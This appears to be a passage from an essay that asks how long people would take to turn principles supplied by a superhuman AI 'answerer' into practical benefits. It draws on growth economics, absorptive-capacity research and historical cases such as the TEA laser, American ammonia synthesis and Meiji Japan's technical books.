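On average, the researchers rated the scientific community's ability to assimilate new tools as the most serious limit. Two called it a moderate limit, four a major one and two a crucial one. Biological and physical time limits, the quality of input data, and the adaptation of institutions came next, with equal average scores. Opinions on the time limits differed widely, with three researchers calling them crucial and one calling them insignificant. One researcher pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount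 of time, and another that a study of an effect after three months can't take less than three months.

Most of them also doubted the highest speed-ups. All seven who rated experiment design thought 100 times was too high. Seven of the eight said the same of hypothesis generation, and seven of the eight thought 25 times was too high for carrying out experiments. They found large gains more plausible for ethics approval and writing papers.

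The eight projects in the survey took 72 months on average. Reviewing the literature and forming hypotheses, the tasks that an answerer's principles would most directly shorten, took only about 6.6 months, or 9 per cent of that time. Interpreting results took another 6 months, running the experiments about 20, and getting the papers published nearly 14. Cognitive tasks as a whole filled 73 per cent of the time, but this contradicts Kelly less than it first appears to, because most of that time went to tasks that the principles would shorten less directly.

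Eight people are too few for precise estimates, and Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that the eight may not be typical. The projects also ended with a published paper, so the averages leave out most of the time a new drug would spend in later trials and approval.

### Ways round the bottlenecks

Amodei gave an early version of the main reply in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He accepts that slow experiments, missing data and human institutions would hold back even a very intelligent AI. But he expects it to find more and more ways round them, and he thinks AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

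He argues, for example, that clinical trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, and researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. Other things being equal, a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients. A trial that enrols 100 patients a month could then finish enrolling in 4 months instead of 16, although researchers would still have to follow each patient for as long as before.

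The same reasoning applies to laboratory work. In the invented timeline, the 12 years of experiments might consist of 72 rounds of two months each. Kelly argues that nobody can make cells grow faster, so each round would still take two months. But an AI that chose every experiment well might need only 24 rounds, which would take four years. If comprehension and design were instant, and approval and spread took as long as before, the treatment would arrive after 10 years instead of 18.

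Hebenstreit and colleagues report some evidence for this. A robotic chemistry system that handled 16 samples in parallel did 688 experiments in 8 days. Doing them by hand, at half a day each, would take about 40 times as long. A company that used AI to develop a drug for pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, reported going from discovery to a preclinical candidate in 18 months instead of the usual five or six years. That is a single project, and the time was saved before any trials in people.

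Another group used AI and robots to engineer proteins in six months, including shipping delays. The usual range was 6 to 12 months. The group thought that better planning could cut the time to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. Robots had already made the laboratory work quick, and much of the remaining delay came from logistics.

Simulation could save more time if it replaced some experiments. Hebenstreit and colleagues left this out of their estimates because its effects are hard to predict. AlphaFold is encouraging because it can often predict in minutes or hours a protein structure that might have taken months or years to determine in a laboratory. But its developers trained it on about 170,000 structures that researchers determined by experiment over several decades. In fields without such a collection, researchers would have to do the experiments first.

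These methods also require an AI that helps choose experiments as well as explaining principles. Amodei imagines a virtual biologist that designs experiments, carries them out by using robots or directing people, and decides what to do next. In the protein project, software used each set of results to choose the next proteins to make. An answerer that gave only principles might explain why one kind of measurement is more informative than another, but it would not choose the next sample or run the laboratory. Without other help, people would have to do that work at their own speed.

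A principle could still shorten some of the wait. Suppose the answerer explained that a certain protein in the blood falls within weeks whenever a treatment slows a disease. Researchers could then measure the protein instead of waiting years for symptoms to change. But regulators probably wouldn't accept the protein as a substitute for symptoms until researchers had shown that it predicts them, which would take at least one long trial.

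## The view that some benefits would never come

The most pessimistic view is that some of an answerer's principles would never bring any practical benefit. Perhaps no human could grasp the principle, or people could grasp it but nobody would put in the effort, or people would understand it but find nothing they could build from it. These failures have different remedies. Money won't help if the principle is beyond human understanding, and better teaching won't help if people already understand it but can't build anything from it.

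### Principles that no human could grasp

In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, and people may be able to grasp things that a monkey cannot. A monkey presumably cannot grasp what an electron is, but electrons are still real. McGinn saw no reason why people should be able to grasp everything real either. He took from the linguist Noam Chomsky a distinction between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which will always elude them.

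McGinn's main example of a mystery is how the brain produces consciousness. He believes some natural property of the brain explains it, but people cannot form a concept of that property. Through introspection we observe our experiences, but not how they depend on the brain. A complete theory would explain how a bat's brain produces a bat's experiences. To understand that theory, we would have to know what those experiences are like, and McGinn thinks we cannot.

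McGinn admits that closure in general is only a possibility, and that a long history of failure on one problem is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". He cites John Locke, who believed that the true science of matter would always be beyond us because our ideas of matter depend so heavily on what we perceive, and he concedes that Locke now looks wrong. If Deutsch's argument that people are universal explainers is sound, it rules out closure altogether.

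The best reply, which doesn't depend on Deutsch's argument, is in Vlerick and Boudry's *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). They distinguish having a true theory from feeling that one understands it. McGinn claims that people could never have the true theory of consciousness, but Vlerick and Boudry think his arguments show only that the theory would baffle us. People might be able to state a theory and test it without ever grasping it intuitively. Quantum mechanics is arguably like this already, since engineers use it to design lasers while physicists still disagree about what it implies about the world.

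This reply is stronger when there is an answerer, because people would not have to discover the theory themselves. If it came as a set of equations, they could calculate with it without understanding it. But Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, points out that scientists use theories they understand to notice errors, find new hypotheses by analogy and connect one field with another. If they had only accurate predictions, they would lose some of this, and might come to need AI to explain theories as well as to produce them.

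Failing to understand the principles would be a worse loss with an answerer that gave only principles, since people would have to find the recipes themselves. A chemist who can only run the equations has to check compounds one by one, when understanding the mechanism would let them rule out whole families at once.

It is also unclear how many practical benefits depend on the kind of theory McGinn has in mind. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without a theory of consciousness. A drug for a heart condition probably depends on proteins and cells, which biologists already have concepts for.

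In "Catching crumbs from the table", a one-page story in *Nature*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined human scientists who had fallen permanently behind. The story is written as a journal editorial, 25 years after anyone last submitted original research. Research now comes from "metahumans", who received brain-altering gene therapy before birth. They share their findings through a direct neural link that ordinary brains cannot use, and journals print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant human readers. Human scientists have therefore turned to interpreting the metahumans' work. They study the translated papers, take metahuman devices apart to learn how they work, and observe metahuman laboratories from a distance.

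People in the story still get many benefits because the metahumans supply finished devices. Users of an answerer that gave only principles would have the translations without the devices. However, the answerer would be trying to explain itself, and its users could ask what a puzzling sentence meant.

Even Chiang's scientists make some progress. Recent experiments have confirmed one scholar's reading of ten-year-old metahuman papers on histocompatibility genetics (the genes that affect whether a body accepts a transplant). In this case, progress was delayed by a decade but not prevented. The editorial adds that human researchers may notice applications that metahumans overlook, because metahumans tend to be unaware of human concerns. *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a 4gravitons blog post about the story, calls this kind of science "oddly familiar".

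### Principles that nobody works on

Vlerick and Boudry do not count it as cognitive closure when people fail to learn something only for lack of time, interest or resources. But a principle left unused for those reasons does no more good than one nobody can understand. In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the computational biologist Matthew Carter fears that many AI discoveries will go unused. He defines the legibility problem as the risk that scientific knowledge generated by AI becomes incompatible with human understanding. He thinks the chief danger is that discoveries become "effectively stranded" in a volume of output that no human institution can parse or use.

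Carter worries that AI systems may use concepts that do not correspond to ours, which raises the same questions as cognitive closure. He expects this mismatch to get worse if AI scientists form their own research communities. Human scientists have usually taken generations to accept a new framework such as germ theory or quantum mechanics, but AI systems might go through several in a few years.

He also worries about the volume of research. He mentions a short story by Steven Peck in which AI generates eight million papers a day. A million scientists would each have to read eight papers a day to keep up, which would leave them little time for experiments.

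He accepts that legibility is a matter of degree. Millions of people take metformin for diabetes, though researchers still don't fully understand how it works. People developed it through a long process that ran from herbal medicine to clinical trials. So doctors had the drug without the principle behind it, while an answerer's users would have the principle and still need to develop the drug. The example shows that people can benefit from a drug they don't fully understand, but it is little evidence of whether they could find the drug from the explanation alone.

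Carter's remedy is to build what he calls an infrastructure for legibility. It would include archives where people could question AI findings, and AI systems designed to explain discoveries rather than make them. He does not want research to slow down.

A simpler reply is that an answerer produces only what people request, and they would mostly request things they wanted to know. The flood of papers that Carter fears would come from AI systems that choose their own questions and publish to each other. If people had too many principles to pursue, they could ask the answerer which ones were most likely to be worth the work.

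Even so, people could neglect a short, clear answer, as they neglected magnesium diboride for decades. Cost could also keep a principle from being used. Suppose that turning a principle into a treatment for a very rare disease would cost $200 million, and that patients and governments would pay $50 million for it. No company would develop it. If better laboratory tools halved the cost every ten years, the project would break even after 20 years, so the treatment would only be delayed. If costs never fell and no charity stepped in, the patients would never benefit, even though every specialist understood the principle.

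### Principles that lead to nothing buildable

In 1969 the physicist Roger Penrose described a way to extract energy from a rotating black hole. Physicists understand the principle well, but the nearest known black hole is more than a thousand light years away. An answerer might give many principles like this one that are true and clear, but applying them would require temperatures, distances or quantities of matter that people cannot reach.

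Medicine has more ordinary cases. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists toxicity and solubility among the problems that still constrain drug development. An answerer might correctly explain that blocking a certain protein would stop a disease. But if healthy cells need the same protein to survive, any drug that blocked it throughout the body would be poisonous, and understanding the mechanism better would not change that.

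The usual reply is that people could look for another route to the same benefit, such as delivering the drug only to the diseased cells or asking the answerer about a different protein. If it told them that no route existed, they would at least save the money. An answerer that gave recipes would face the same physical limits, so these failures aren't a reason to object to withholding recipes.

A failure counts only if a recipe exists but people cannot find it. Chemists often put the number of possible small drug-like molecules at around 10^60. If a principle ruled out all but one in a billion of these, and laboratories tested a million of the remaining molecules a year, the search would take 10^45 years.

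Chemists instead make a molecule that works a little, change part of it, and keep the change if it helps. A molecule with 20 positions and 1,000 possible groups of atoms for each also has 10^60 combinations. Finding the right one is hopeless if nothing works until every position is right, but it takes at most 20,000 tests if chemists can tell when each individual position is right. Real molecules are harder to improve, because a good change in one place can spoil another. But the example suggests that the most useful principle may be one that shows people how to measure their progress.

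### When a lag becomes permanent

Economists have studied a similar question about countries, which is whether those behind the technological frontier will follow it at a distance or fall further and further behind. The standard model comes from Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. It compares T, the level of technology that would prevail if everyone adopted new techniques at once, with A, the level that people actually use. A grows according to

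A′/A = c × (T − A)/A

Here A′ is the yearly increase in A, so the left-hand side is users' growth rate. The number c measures how readily they take up new techniques, and Nelson and Phelps assume that it rises with education. Their evidence came from American farming, where better-educated farmers tended to adopt profitable innovations earlier. Less-educated farmers got less out of technical journals, so it was prudent for them to wait until their more educated friends had succeeded with a technique.

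If T stopped growing, a c of 5 per cent would mean that users closed a twentieth of the remaining gap each year, and half of it in about 14 years. If T keeps growing at a steady rate g, users end up growing at the same rate. This happens when c × (T − A)/A equals g, which makes T/A equal to 1 + g/c. The lag is the time the frontier takes to grow by that factor:

lag = ln(1 + g/c)/g

Benhabib and Spiegel (2005), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared this with a logistic model, in which

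A′/A = c × (1 − A/T)

In this version, the lag settles at −ln(1 − g/c)/g if c is greater than g. If c is smaller than g, the lag grows without limit. The growth rates below are illustrative, not measured from any answerer.

| Frontier growth (g) | Users' rate (c) | Nelson–Phelps lag | Nelson–Phelps T/A | Logistic lag | Logistic T/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 17 years | 1.4 | 26 years | 1.7 |
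| 2% | 1.5% | 42 years | 2.3 | no limit | no limit |
| 10% | 5% | 11 years | 3 | no limit | no limit |

In the Nelson–Phelps model, a faster frontier shortens the lag from 17 years to 11. The lag measures how long ago the frontier was where users are now, and a faster frontier was there more recently. But users are much further behind in level, with the frontier three times as advanced as their practice instead of 1.4 times.

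When the frontier moves very slowly, both models give the same lag, about 20 years if c is 5 per cent. The lags they give diverge as the frontier speeds up, and a superhuman answerer would presumably move it very fast.

Whether some benefits would never come, rather than come late, depends on whether there is a ceiling on how fast users can learn. If c is again 5 per cent and the frontier is ten times as advanced as practice, users advance by 45 per cent a year in the Nelson–Phelps model and by 4.5 per cent in the logistic model. If the frontier is a hundred times as advanced, the figures are 495 per cent and 4.95 per cent. The gap in the Nelson–Phelps model therefore always becomes wide enough for users to advance as fast as the frontier, but in the logistic model their growth can never exceed c.

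People might well learn faster when they are further behind, because a larger stock of unused principles lets them choose better ones. But a scientist with a hundred times as much to read does not read a hundred times as fast. Benhabib and Spiegel suggest that technologies far ahead of a country's own may be harder to adopt, partly because a frontier technique may not suit a country with very different resources. Weitzman's argument that people can process only so many ideas also supports a ceiling on how fast they learn. On balance, a ceiling seems more realistic for an answerer's users.

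Even where the table shows "no limit", every benefit in the model eventually arrives. Suppose users start level with the frontier, which then grows at 10 per cent while c is 5 per cent. In the logistic model, users reach the frontier's year-20 level in about year 53, and its year-40 level in about year 94. Each benefit takes longer than the one before. A benefit never comes only if something outside the model stops it, such as cognitive closure, which would in effect make c zero for that principle.

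In Benhabib and Spiegel's full model, users also make discoveries of their own, and they keep pace if c plus the growth from their own research exceeds the frontier's growth. In the table's second row, where c is 1.5 per cent and the frontier grows at 2 per cent, another 1 per cent a year from users' own research would reduce the endless lag to about 55 years. This gives human scientists a reason to keep doing research after an answerer has surpassed them.

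### Evidence from 84 countries

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the models on 84 countries between 1960 and 1995. They measured total factor productivity, which is the output that the amounts of capital and labour do not account for, and compared it with the average years of schooling of people over 25. In a 2002 draft of the study, they estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to catch up with the United States. The logistic model predicted that countries below that threshold would fall further behind, and 22 of the 27 did over the next 35 years. The exceptions were Botswana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Syria.

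Benhabib and Spiegel say that this apparent success for the model is not a formal test. They estimated the threshold from the same 35 years of growth that they then used to check it. Other versions of their equation give thresholds from 1.3 to 2.75 years of schooling.

The growth rates listed in the draft show that only 32 of the 84 countries grew faster than the United States, not 49 as the draft states. The higher figure would make falling behind unusual for a country above the threshold. By the listed rates, 29 of the 56 countries above the threshold, excluding the United States, fell further behind (52 per cent), compared with 22 of the 27 below it (81 per cent). Low schooling still went with falling behind, but the link was much weaker than the 22 out of 27 suggests on its own.

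The direct comparison of the two models is also weak. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated a parameter that equals 1 in the logistic model and −1 in the Nelson–Phelps model. Their main estimates were 2.3 and 3.2. Neither differed significantly from 1, but they were significantly above zero only at the 10 per cent level, a lenient standard. When they used average schooling over the whole period, the estimates fell to about 1.2 and no longer differed significantly from zero. The data favour the logistic model but are not conclusive.

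Other research does support the idea of a threshold. *Multinational enterprises, technology diffusion, and host country productivity growth* (Xu, 2000) studied American multinationals in 40 countries from 1966 to 1994. The technology they transferred raised productivity in developed countries but not in less developed ones. Xu concluded that a country needs a minimum level of human capital to benefit from the transfer.

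Most of the countries below the threshold also rose above it by expanding schooling. By 1995 the estimated threshold had risen to 1.95 years of schooling, because Americans had become better educated, but only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. The prediction that countries would fall behind without limit assumed that their schooling would not improve.

### How far countries resemble an answerer's users

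The models apply to this question better than the numbers do. We can't learn anything about chemists with doctorates from a threshold of 1.78 years of schooling. A country's productivity depends on wars, trade policy and disease as well as knowledge. When Benhabib and Spiegel added factors such as life expectancy, climate and openness to trade, the link they had found between schooling and a country's own innovation became less reliable, but the catch-up effect remained.

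Users of an answerer that gave only principles would be worse off in one respect than a poor country in 1960, because nobody anywhere would have built what the principles make possible. By contrast, Nelson and Phelps define the frontier as techniques that innovators can already use. A country that wanted a steel mill could buy the machines, hire foreign engineers and send students abroad to see one working. For the answerer's users, c would probably be lower than it is for countries copying each other, but nobody has measured it.

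In other respects the users would be better off than Mali. They could choose their questions to suit their equipment, whereas the United States did not design its technology to suit Mali. The answerer's teaching should also raise c. However, the users would have less room than Mali to raise c through ordinary schooling, because most of them would already have had 20 years of it.

People could also slow the frontier, which no poor country could do. If they stopped asking for new principles, g would fall to zero, and in both models they would eventually catch up as long as c was above zero. But this would not bring any benefit sooner, because in both models users learn faster when the frontier is further ahead. Asking fewer questions would help only if surplus principles led people to waste their effort, as Carter fears, and neither model includes that effect.

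## What a recipient must already know to use outside knowledge

The three views first disagree about how much people must already know, and know how to do, before they can use a principle. People who think principles are enough assume that a good laboratory already has most of what it needs, as hospitals did when they read about X-rays. People who expect a long delay, or no benefit at all, assume that no laboratory would have the methods or skills to apply a principle far ahead of current science. Economists have studied a similar question about firms that try to profit from research done elsewhere.

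### Research as a way of learning

In the 1980s economists usually treated research as something a firm does to produce new information. If the information leaks to competitors, they gain without paying, so leaks should discourage research. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that firms also do research in order to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. In their model, the useful knowledge that a firm gains is

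z = M + γ × (θ × ΣMj + T)

Here M is the firm's own research, ΣMj is the total research of the other firms in its industry, θ is the fraction of their findings that leaks out, and T is public science. The firm's absorptive capacity, γ, is the fraction of the leaked findings and public science that it can use. It ranges from 0, when the firm can use none of this outside knowledge, to 1, when it can use all of it.

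The model's central assumption is that a firm that does more research of its own understands more of other people's. When outside knowledge is harder to learn, a firm doing the same amount of research understands less of it, but additional research improves its understanding more. A firm's own research therefore matters most where other people's findings are hardest to learn.

Cohen and Levinthal did not specify the exact relationship. One formula that fits their assumptions is γ = 1 − β × (½)^(M/10), where β measures difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1. Each additional 10 units of a firm's own research halves the share of outside knowledge that it can't use. Suppose other firms have produced 100 units of knowledge, half of it leaks out, and public science adds 50 units. The firm then has 100 units of outside knowledge available to it.

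| Own research (M) | γ, easy knowledge (β = 0.2) | z, easy knowledge | γ, hard knowledge (β = 1) | z, hard knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 115 | 0.75 | 95 |

When outside knowledge is easy to learn, the firm's first 10 units of research raise its total knowledge by 20 units, 10 from its own findings and 10 from outside. When outside knowledge is hard to learn, the same research raises the total by 60 units, 10 from the firm's own findings and 50 from outside.

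### Adding an answerer to the model

An answerer would increase T. Suppose it adds 200 units of hard knowledge, raising T from 50 to 250. A firm with 10 units of its own research would go from 60 units of useful knowledge to 160, but a firm with no research of its own would still have no useful knowledge. If a firm with 20 units closed its laboratory because the answerer now supplied the science, its useful knowledge would fall from 95 units to zero.

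Even these figures are too high, because a firm's research does not help it equally with all outside knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue in *Absorptive Capacity* that absorptive capacity is specific to a field. Suppose the firm with 20 units can use three quarters of the old outside knowledge but only 2 per cent of the answerer's 200 units. The answerer then adds 4 units to the firm's 95. No laboratory has done its own research on a principle far past the frontier, so γ for such a principle would start close to zero everywhere.

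How readily researchers could use a new principle depends on how much it has in common with what they already know. Cohen and Levinthal cite an experiment in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who had never programmed. The Pascal students had never used LISP, but they understood the concepts behind it. A physicist who has spent years on conventional superconductors would have the same advantage with a new mechanism that also involved electron pairs.

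How the answerer presented a principle would also affect β. Cohen and Levinthal argue that outside knowledge is easier to learn when it is written down explicitly and aimed at the firm's own problems. University research often meets neither condition well for a particular firm, but an answerer could meet both, since people could ask it about their own problems. But knowledge is harder to learn when it is complex, when each finding builds on earlier ones, and when the field moves fast. An answerer that produced a long chain of new principles in a month would make the field move very fast, and a firm in such a field needs a larger staff just to keep up.

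In the model, raising the hard knowledge within reach from 100 units to 300 raises the value of a firm's first 10 units of research from 60 to 160. Cohen and Levinthal therefore expect more public science to make firms do more research where learning is hard. If they are right, an answerer could raise the demand for human scientists.

*Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, Aghion and Jaravel's 2015 review of research that followed from the model, describes an exception. When absorptive capacity is very low, it argues, more outside knowledge may not give firms any more reason to build that capacity. The formula above can't produce this result, because it makes the first units of research the most useful. But suppose a firm has to spend 50 units building a new instrument before it can learn anything. If it has only 10 units to spend, it has no reason to begin, however many principles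 are available. This is close to the threshold in the models of countries that never catch up.

Cohen and Levinthal describe a related trap, which they call lockout. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never use new findings in it, however valuable they are. One cause is that its staff can no longer tell which findings matter, so they see no reason to start investing again. The other is that each year's learning builds on the last, so starting again gets more expensive. An answerer could help with the first problem by telling the firm which findings were important, but it would do much less to reduce the cost of starting again.

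### Who in the laboratory has to understand

Even if a firm hires one brilliant theorist to question the answerer all day, the theorist's colleagues need enough background to understand what they are told, and the more specialised they are, the more background they need. Cohen and Levinthal call people in the theorist's position gatekeepers. They watch for outside findings and translate them into terms their colleagues can follow. But a furnace technician who has never heard of an energy gap won't know which impurities to worry about, even if the theorist explains the new mechanism perfectly.

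Hiring a whole team would help more, but probably not quickly. Cohen and Levinthal cite a study that found considerable delays before new technical staff became part of a firm's work, especially in product and process development. Newcomers have to learn the firm's equipment, routines and customers, much of it on the job. Cohen and Levinthal also warn that difficulties are likely when one unit designs something and simply hands it to another. They credit Japanese firms with avoiding this by moving research staff through marketing and manufacturing, often for several years.

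An answerer that gave principles and left the rest to people would be an extreme case of such a handover. Its users could ask it questions afterwards, but it would never have worked in their factory.

### Evidence from firms and industries

Cohen and Levinthal could not measure γ directly. They reasoned that if firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more on it where useful outside knowledge is harder to absorb. They tested this on 1,719 business units of 318 American firms, using sales and research spending from 1975 to 1977. In a separate survey, research managers had rated on a seven-point scale how relevant each of 11 sciences was to technical progress in their industry. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that basic sciences such as physics are harder for a firm to learn from than applied ones such as metallurgy, because basic scientists rarely have the firm's problems in mind.

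The results fitted the prediction. In one of their main estimates, an extra point of relevance for a basic science was associated with research spending that was higher by about 0.19 per cent of sales, while for an applied science spending was lower by about 0.08 per cent of sales. Computer science, though an applied science, behaved more like a basic one, and Cohen and Levinthal suggest that this was because it was advancing so fast. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms seemed to spend more on research where more of it leaked out, which is the opposite of what the usual theory predicts.

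This evidence is indirect because it concerns what firms spent rather than what they learned. Industries that depend on physics may spend more simply because physics gives them more products worth developing.

Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen (2004), in *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D*, looked at productivity instead of spending. They followed industries in twelve OECD countries and compared each one with the same industry in the country where it was most productive. They related an industry's productivity growth to its research spending, its distance behind the leader, and the product of the two. They included the product to test whether research helped an industry to learn as well as to invent. If it did, a given amount of research would raise growth more in an industry that was further behind, because that industry would have more to learn.

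They found both effects. Aghion and Jaravel point out that anyone who ignores the learning effect will greatly underestimate research's value to society. The finding supports the assumption that γ rises with M. But these industries, like the countries in the catch-up studies, were learning techniques that others already used, whereas an answerer's users would be working from principles that no one had yet put into practice.

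Aghion and Jaravel also describe a study of American states, which found that research education did more for growth in states close to the productivity frontier, while two-year colleges did more in states further behind. A superhuman answerer would leave every laboratory far behind the frontier of theory, so laboratories might gain more from extra technicians than from extra theorists. But the finding may not carry over, because the lagging states were also copying methods that worked elsewhere.

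### Scientists cut off from foreign research

A better test would change the supply of outside knowledge suddenly, for reasons unrelated to the people using it. The First World War did something like this by dividing scientists into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. Allied scientists then boycotted their Central colleagues until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies what happened to the work of scientists who had depended on the other side's research.

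Scientists in the two camps lost much of their contact during the First World War. Arrival stamps at Harvard's library show that a German journal of analytical chemistry took about 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven between 1915 and 1918. The share of citations to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85 per cent relative to citations of work from home. Citations to the other camp's prewar work did not fall in this way, which suggests that scientists had not seen the new papers, rather than that they refused to cite an enemy.

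Iaria and colleagues then compared fields that had relied on the other camp's research to different degrees. Before the war, 32 per cent of American biochemists' citations to frontier research were to work from the other camp, mostly German, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on foreign frontier research also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. "Magnetron", for example, appeared in patents 9,638 times.

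Iaria and colleagues checked whether deaths or war work could have caused some of this. They found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died at unusual rates, and the results held when they left out the chemists, who did most of the weapons research.

Scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research lost the most output, at least twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. People who could already use such knowledge had gained a great deal from it. This is encouraging, because a superhuman answerer's principles would presumably be better than anything in the top 1 per cent.

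Iaria and colleagues also found that scientists of above-median productivity lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the rest. They take this as a sign that better scientists make more use of frontier research, as Cohen and Levinthal's model predicts. But productive scientists also had more papers to lose, which weakens the comparison. If someone who publishes two papers a year and someone who publishes one every five years both lose 30 per cent of their output, the first loses ten times as many papers.

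The study has a more serious limit for the question about principles. A German chemistry journal contained measurements, methods and descriptions of apparatus as well as theories, and scientists who stopped receiving it lost all of these at once. They had also spent years working close to the research they lost. So the study shows how much outside knowledge helps people with a high γ, but an answerer's first users might have a very low γ.

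### The TEA laser

The model treats absorptive capacity as a single number, but some of the knowledge a laboratory needs is tacit. The sociologist Harry Collins studied an example in *The TEA Set* (1974). A TEA laser produces short, powerful pulses by passing an electric discharge across carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. Earlier carbon-dioxide lasers needed gas at low pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the design in 1970, and several British laboratories set out to copy it.

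Collins interviewed the scientists and found that nobody had built a working laser from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or moves between laboratories. Talking to someone who knew the literature but had never built a laser did not help, and even contact with a successful builder was not always enough.

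These scientists understood the physics and had published descriptions of the device to work from, yet they still failed. An answerer that gave only principles would leave out such descriptions, so on its face this is strong evidence that people would struggle with principles alone.

Secrecy was part of the trouble, though, because the laboratories were competing. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but didn't volunteer everything they knew. Other details went unmentioned because nobody knew that they mattered. For example, the wires to the electrodes had to be short, because long ones slowed the discharge. A builder who copied the layout of a working laser would get this right without knowing it mattered, while one who arranged the parts more conveniently could end up with a laser that didn't work and not know why.

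An answerer could have helped with the wires by explaining that the discharge has to build up very quickly and that any long conductor in the circuit will delay it. A physicist who heard this general principle would go and measure the wires. So some knowledge is tacit only because its holders don't understand what they are doing, and with better theory they could put it into words. Other skills, such as polishing a mirror or noticing that a discharge sounds wrong, would still take practice.

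A reader's comment on a Cosmos Institute essay usefully distinguishes tacit knowledge from the need for trial and error. The British scientists needed tacit knowledge that other laboratories already had, so they could get it by visiting. Nobody would yet have the skill to apply an answerer's new principle, and there would be no working device to visit. Its users would be in the position of the Canadians who invented the type of laser Collins studied, who also had nobody to copy and succeeded by experimenting. Collins's study is therefore better evidence that people with written knowledge still have to do practical work than that they need a teacher to do it.

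### Ammonia in America

The same problem arose on an industrial scale when American engineers tried to reproduce the Haber–Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and explosives from nitrogen and hydrogen:

N2 + 3H2 ⇌ 2NH3

The principle behind making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen is in any chemistry textbook. Four volumes of gas become two, so high pressure favours ammonia. The reaction gives off heat, so low temperature also favours ammonia, but the reaction is then far too slow without a catalyst. Fritz Haber demonstrated the process on a laboratory bench in 1909. Carl Bosch and his colleagues at the German company BASF then had to design steel vessels that could withstand hot hydrogen at high pressure, and they tested thousands of substances to find a good catalyst. Their factory at Oppau opened in 1913.

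The United States entered the war in April 1917, and a law passed that October allowed Americans to use enemy-owned patents. The government built a plant at Sheffield, Alabama, to make ammonia by a modified version of the process, but the plant never worked properly and produced very little. BASF's patents covered the apparatus, pressures and temperatures but disclosed little about how to prepare the catalyst.

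Users of an answerer that gave only principles would face a similar gap. They would know what conditions the reaction needed and why, but would lack the catalyst that made it practical. The answerer would leave it out to protect the public, while BASF did so to protect its business, but chemists would still have to find it themselves.

The Americans did eventually succeed. The government set up a laboratory in 1919 to study nitrogen, and a company in Syracuse, New York, began making synthetic ammonia commercially in 1921. That was about four years after the Americans had started in earnest, roughly as long as BASF had taken to get from Haber's demonstration to Oppau. The comparison is rough, because the Syracuse plant was small, American chemists had done some work before 1917, and the end of the war removed the urgency. But it suggests that the patents saved much less time than one might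 expect, and that the missing knowledge delayed the Americans by years rather than decades.

German patents may have been more useful in the longer run. Iaria and colleagues cite a study which found that compulsory licensing of these patents after the war increased patenting by American inventors in the 1930s. Cohen and Levinthal's model would predict a delay of ten years or more if American chemists first had to build up their own expertise, although the economy of the 1930s differed from that of the 1920s in many other ways.

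### Technical books in Meiji Japan

A much larger case suggests the opposite. Japan opened to free trade in 1858 and began sweeping reforms in 1868, but 25 years after the opening, 80 per cent of its exports were still primary products such as raw materials. Between 1883 and 1896, the share of manufactured goods in its exports tripled, and it stayed near 60 per cent until the Second World War. By 1910, Japan's modern textile mills produced 96 per cent as much per unit of capital as British ones, and its modern weaving mills produced 98 per cent as much. In China the figures were 79 and 66 per cent.

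In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) argue that the change came when Japanese people could read about Western technology in their own language. They searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. In 1870, 84 per cent of them were in English, French, German or Italian, and 71 books were in Arabic. Japanese started with similarly few, but by 1890 it had more technical books than any language except English and French.

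Translators first needed words for things that had no Japanese name. Private publishers could not easily solve this, because a new term is useful only if others adopt it too. The Japanese government produced a large dictionary of technical terms and then paid for many translations. Of the translators whose affiliations Juhász and colleagues traced, 74 per cent were government employees. An answerer that used new concepts would create the same need for a shared vocabulary. It could write its own dictionary in minutes, but its terms might not refer to things people could go and look at, as the Japanese terms for steam engines and looms did.

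Juhász and colleagues tested their explanation by measuring how relevant British inventions were to each industry, based on how closely the wording of its technical manuals matched that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile manuals share much of their language with the patents, and manuals for charcoal makers share less. If books were the cause, Japanese industries with a closer match should have grown faster, but only once the books existed.

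Juhász and colleagues found that when an industry scored one standard deviation higher, its exports grew 12 percentage points faster a year and its productivity 1.2 points faster. The pattern appeared only after Japan had caught up in access to technical books. It was weaker in places where people spoke one of the four main European technical languages, and on average it was absent in other regions. They conclude that access to such books may have been necessary for industrialisation, though not sufficient.

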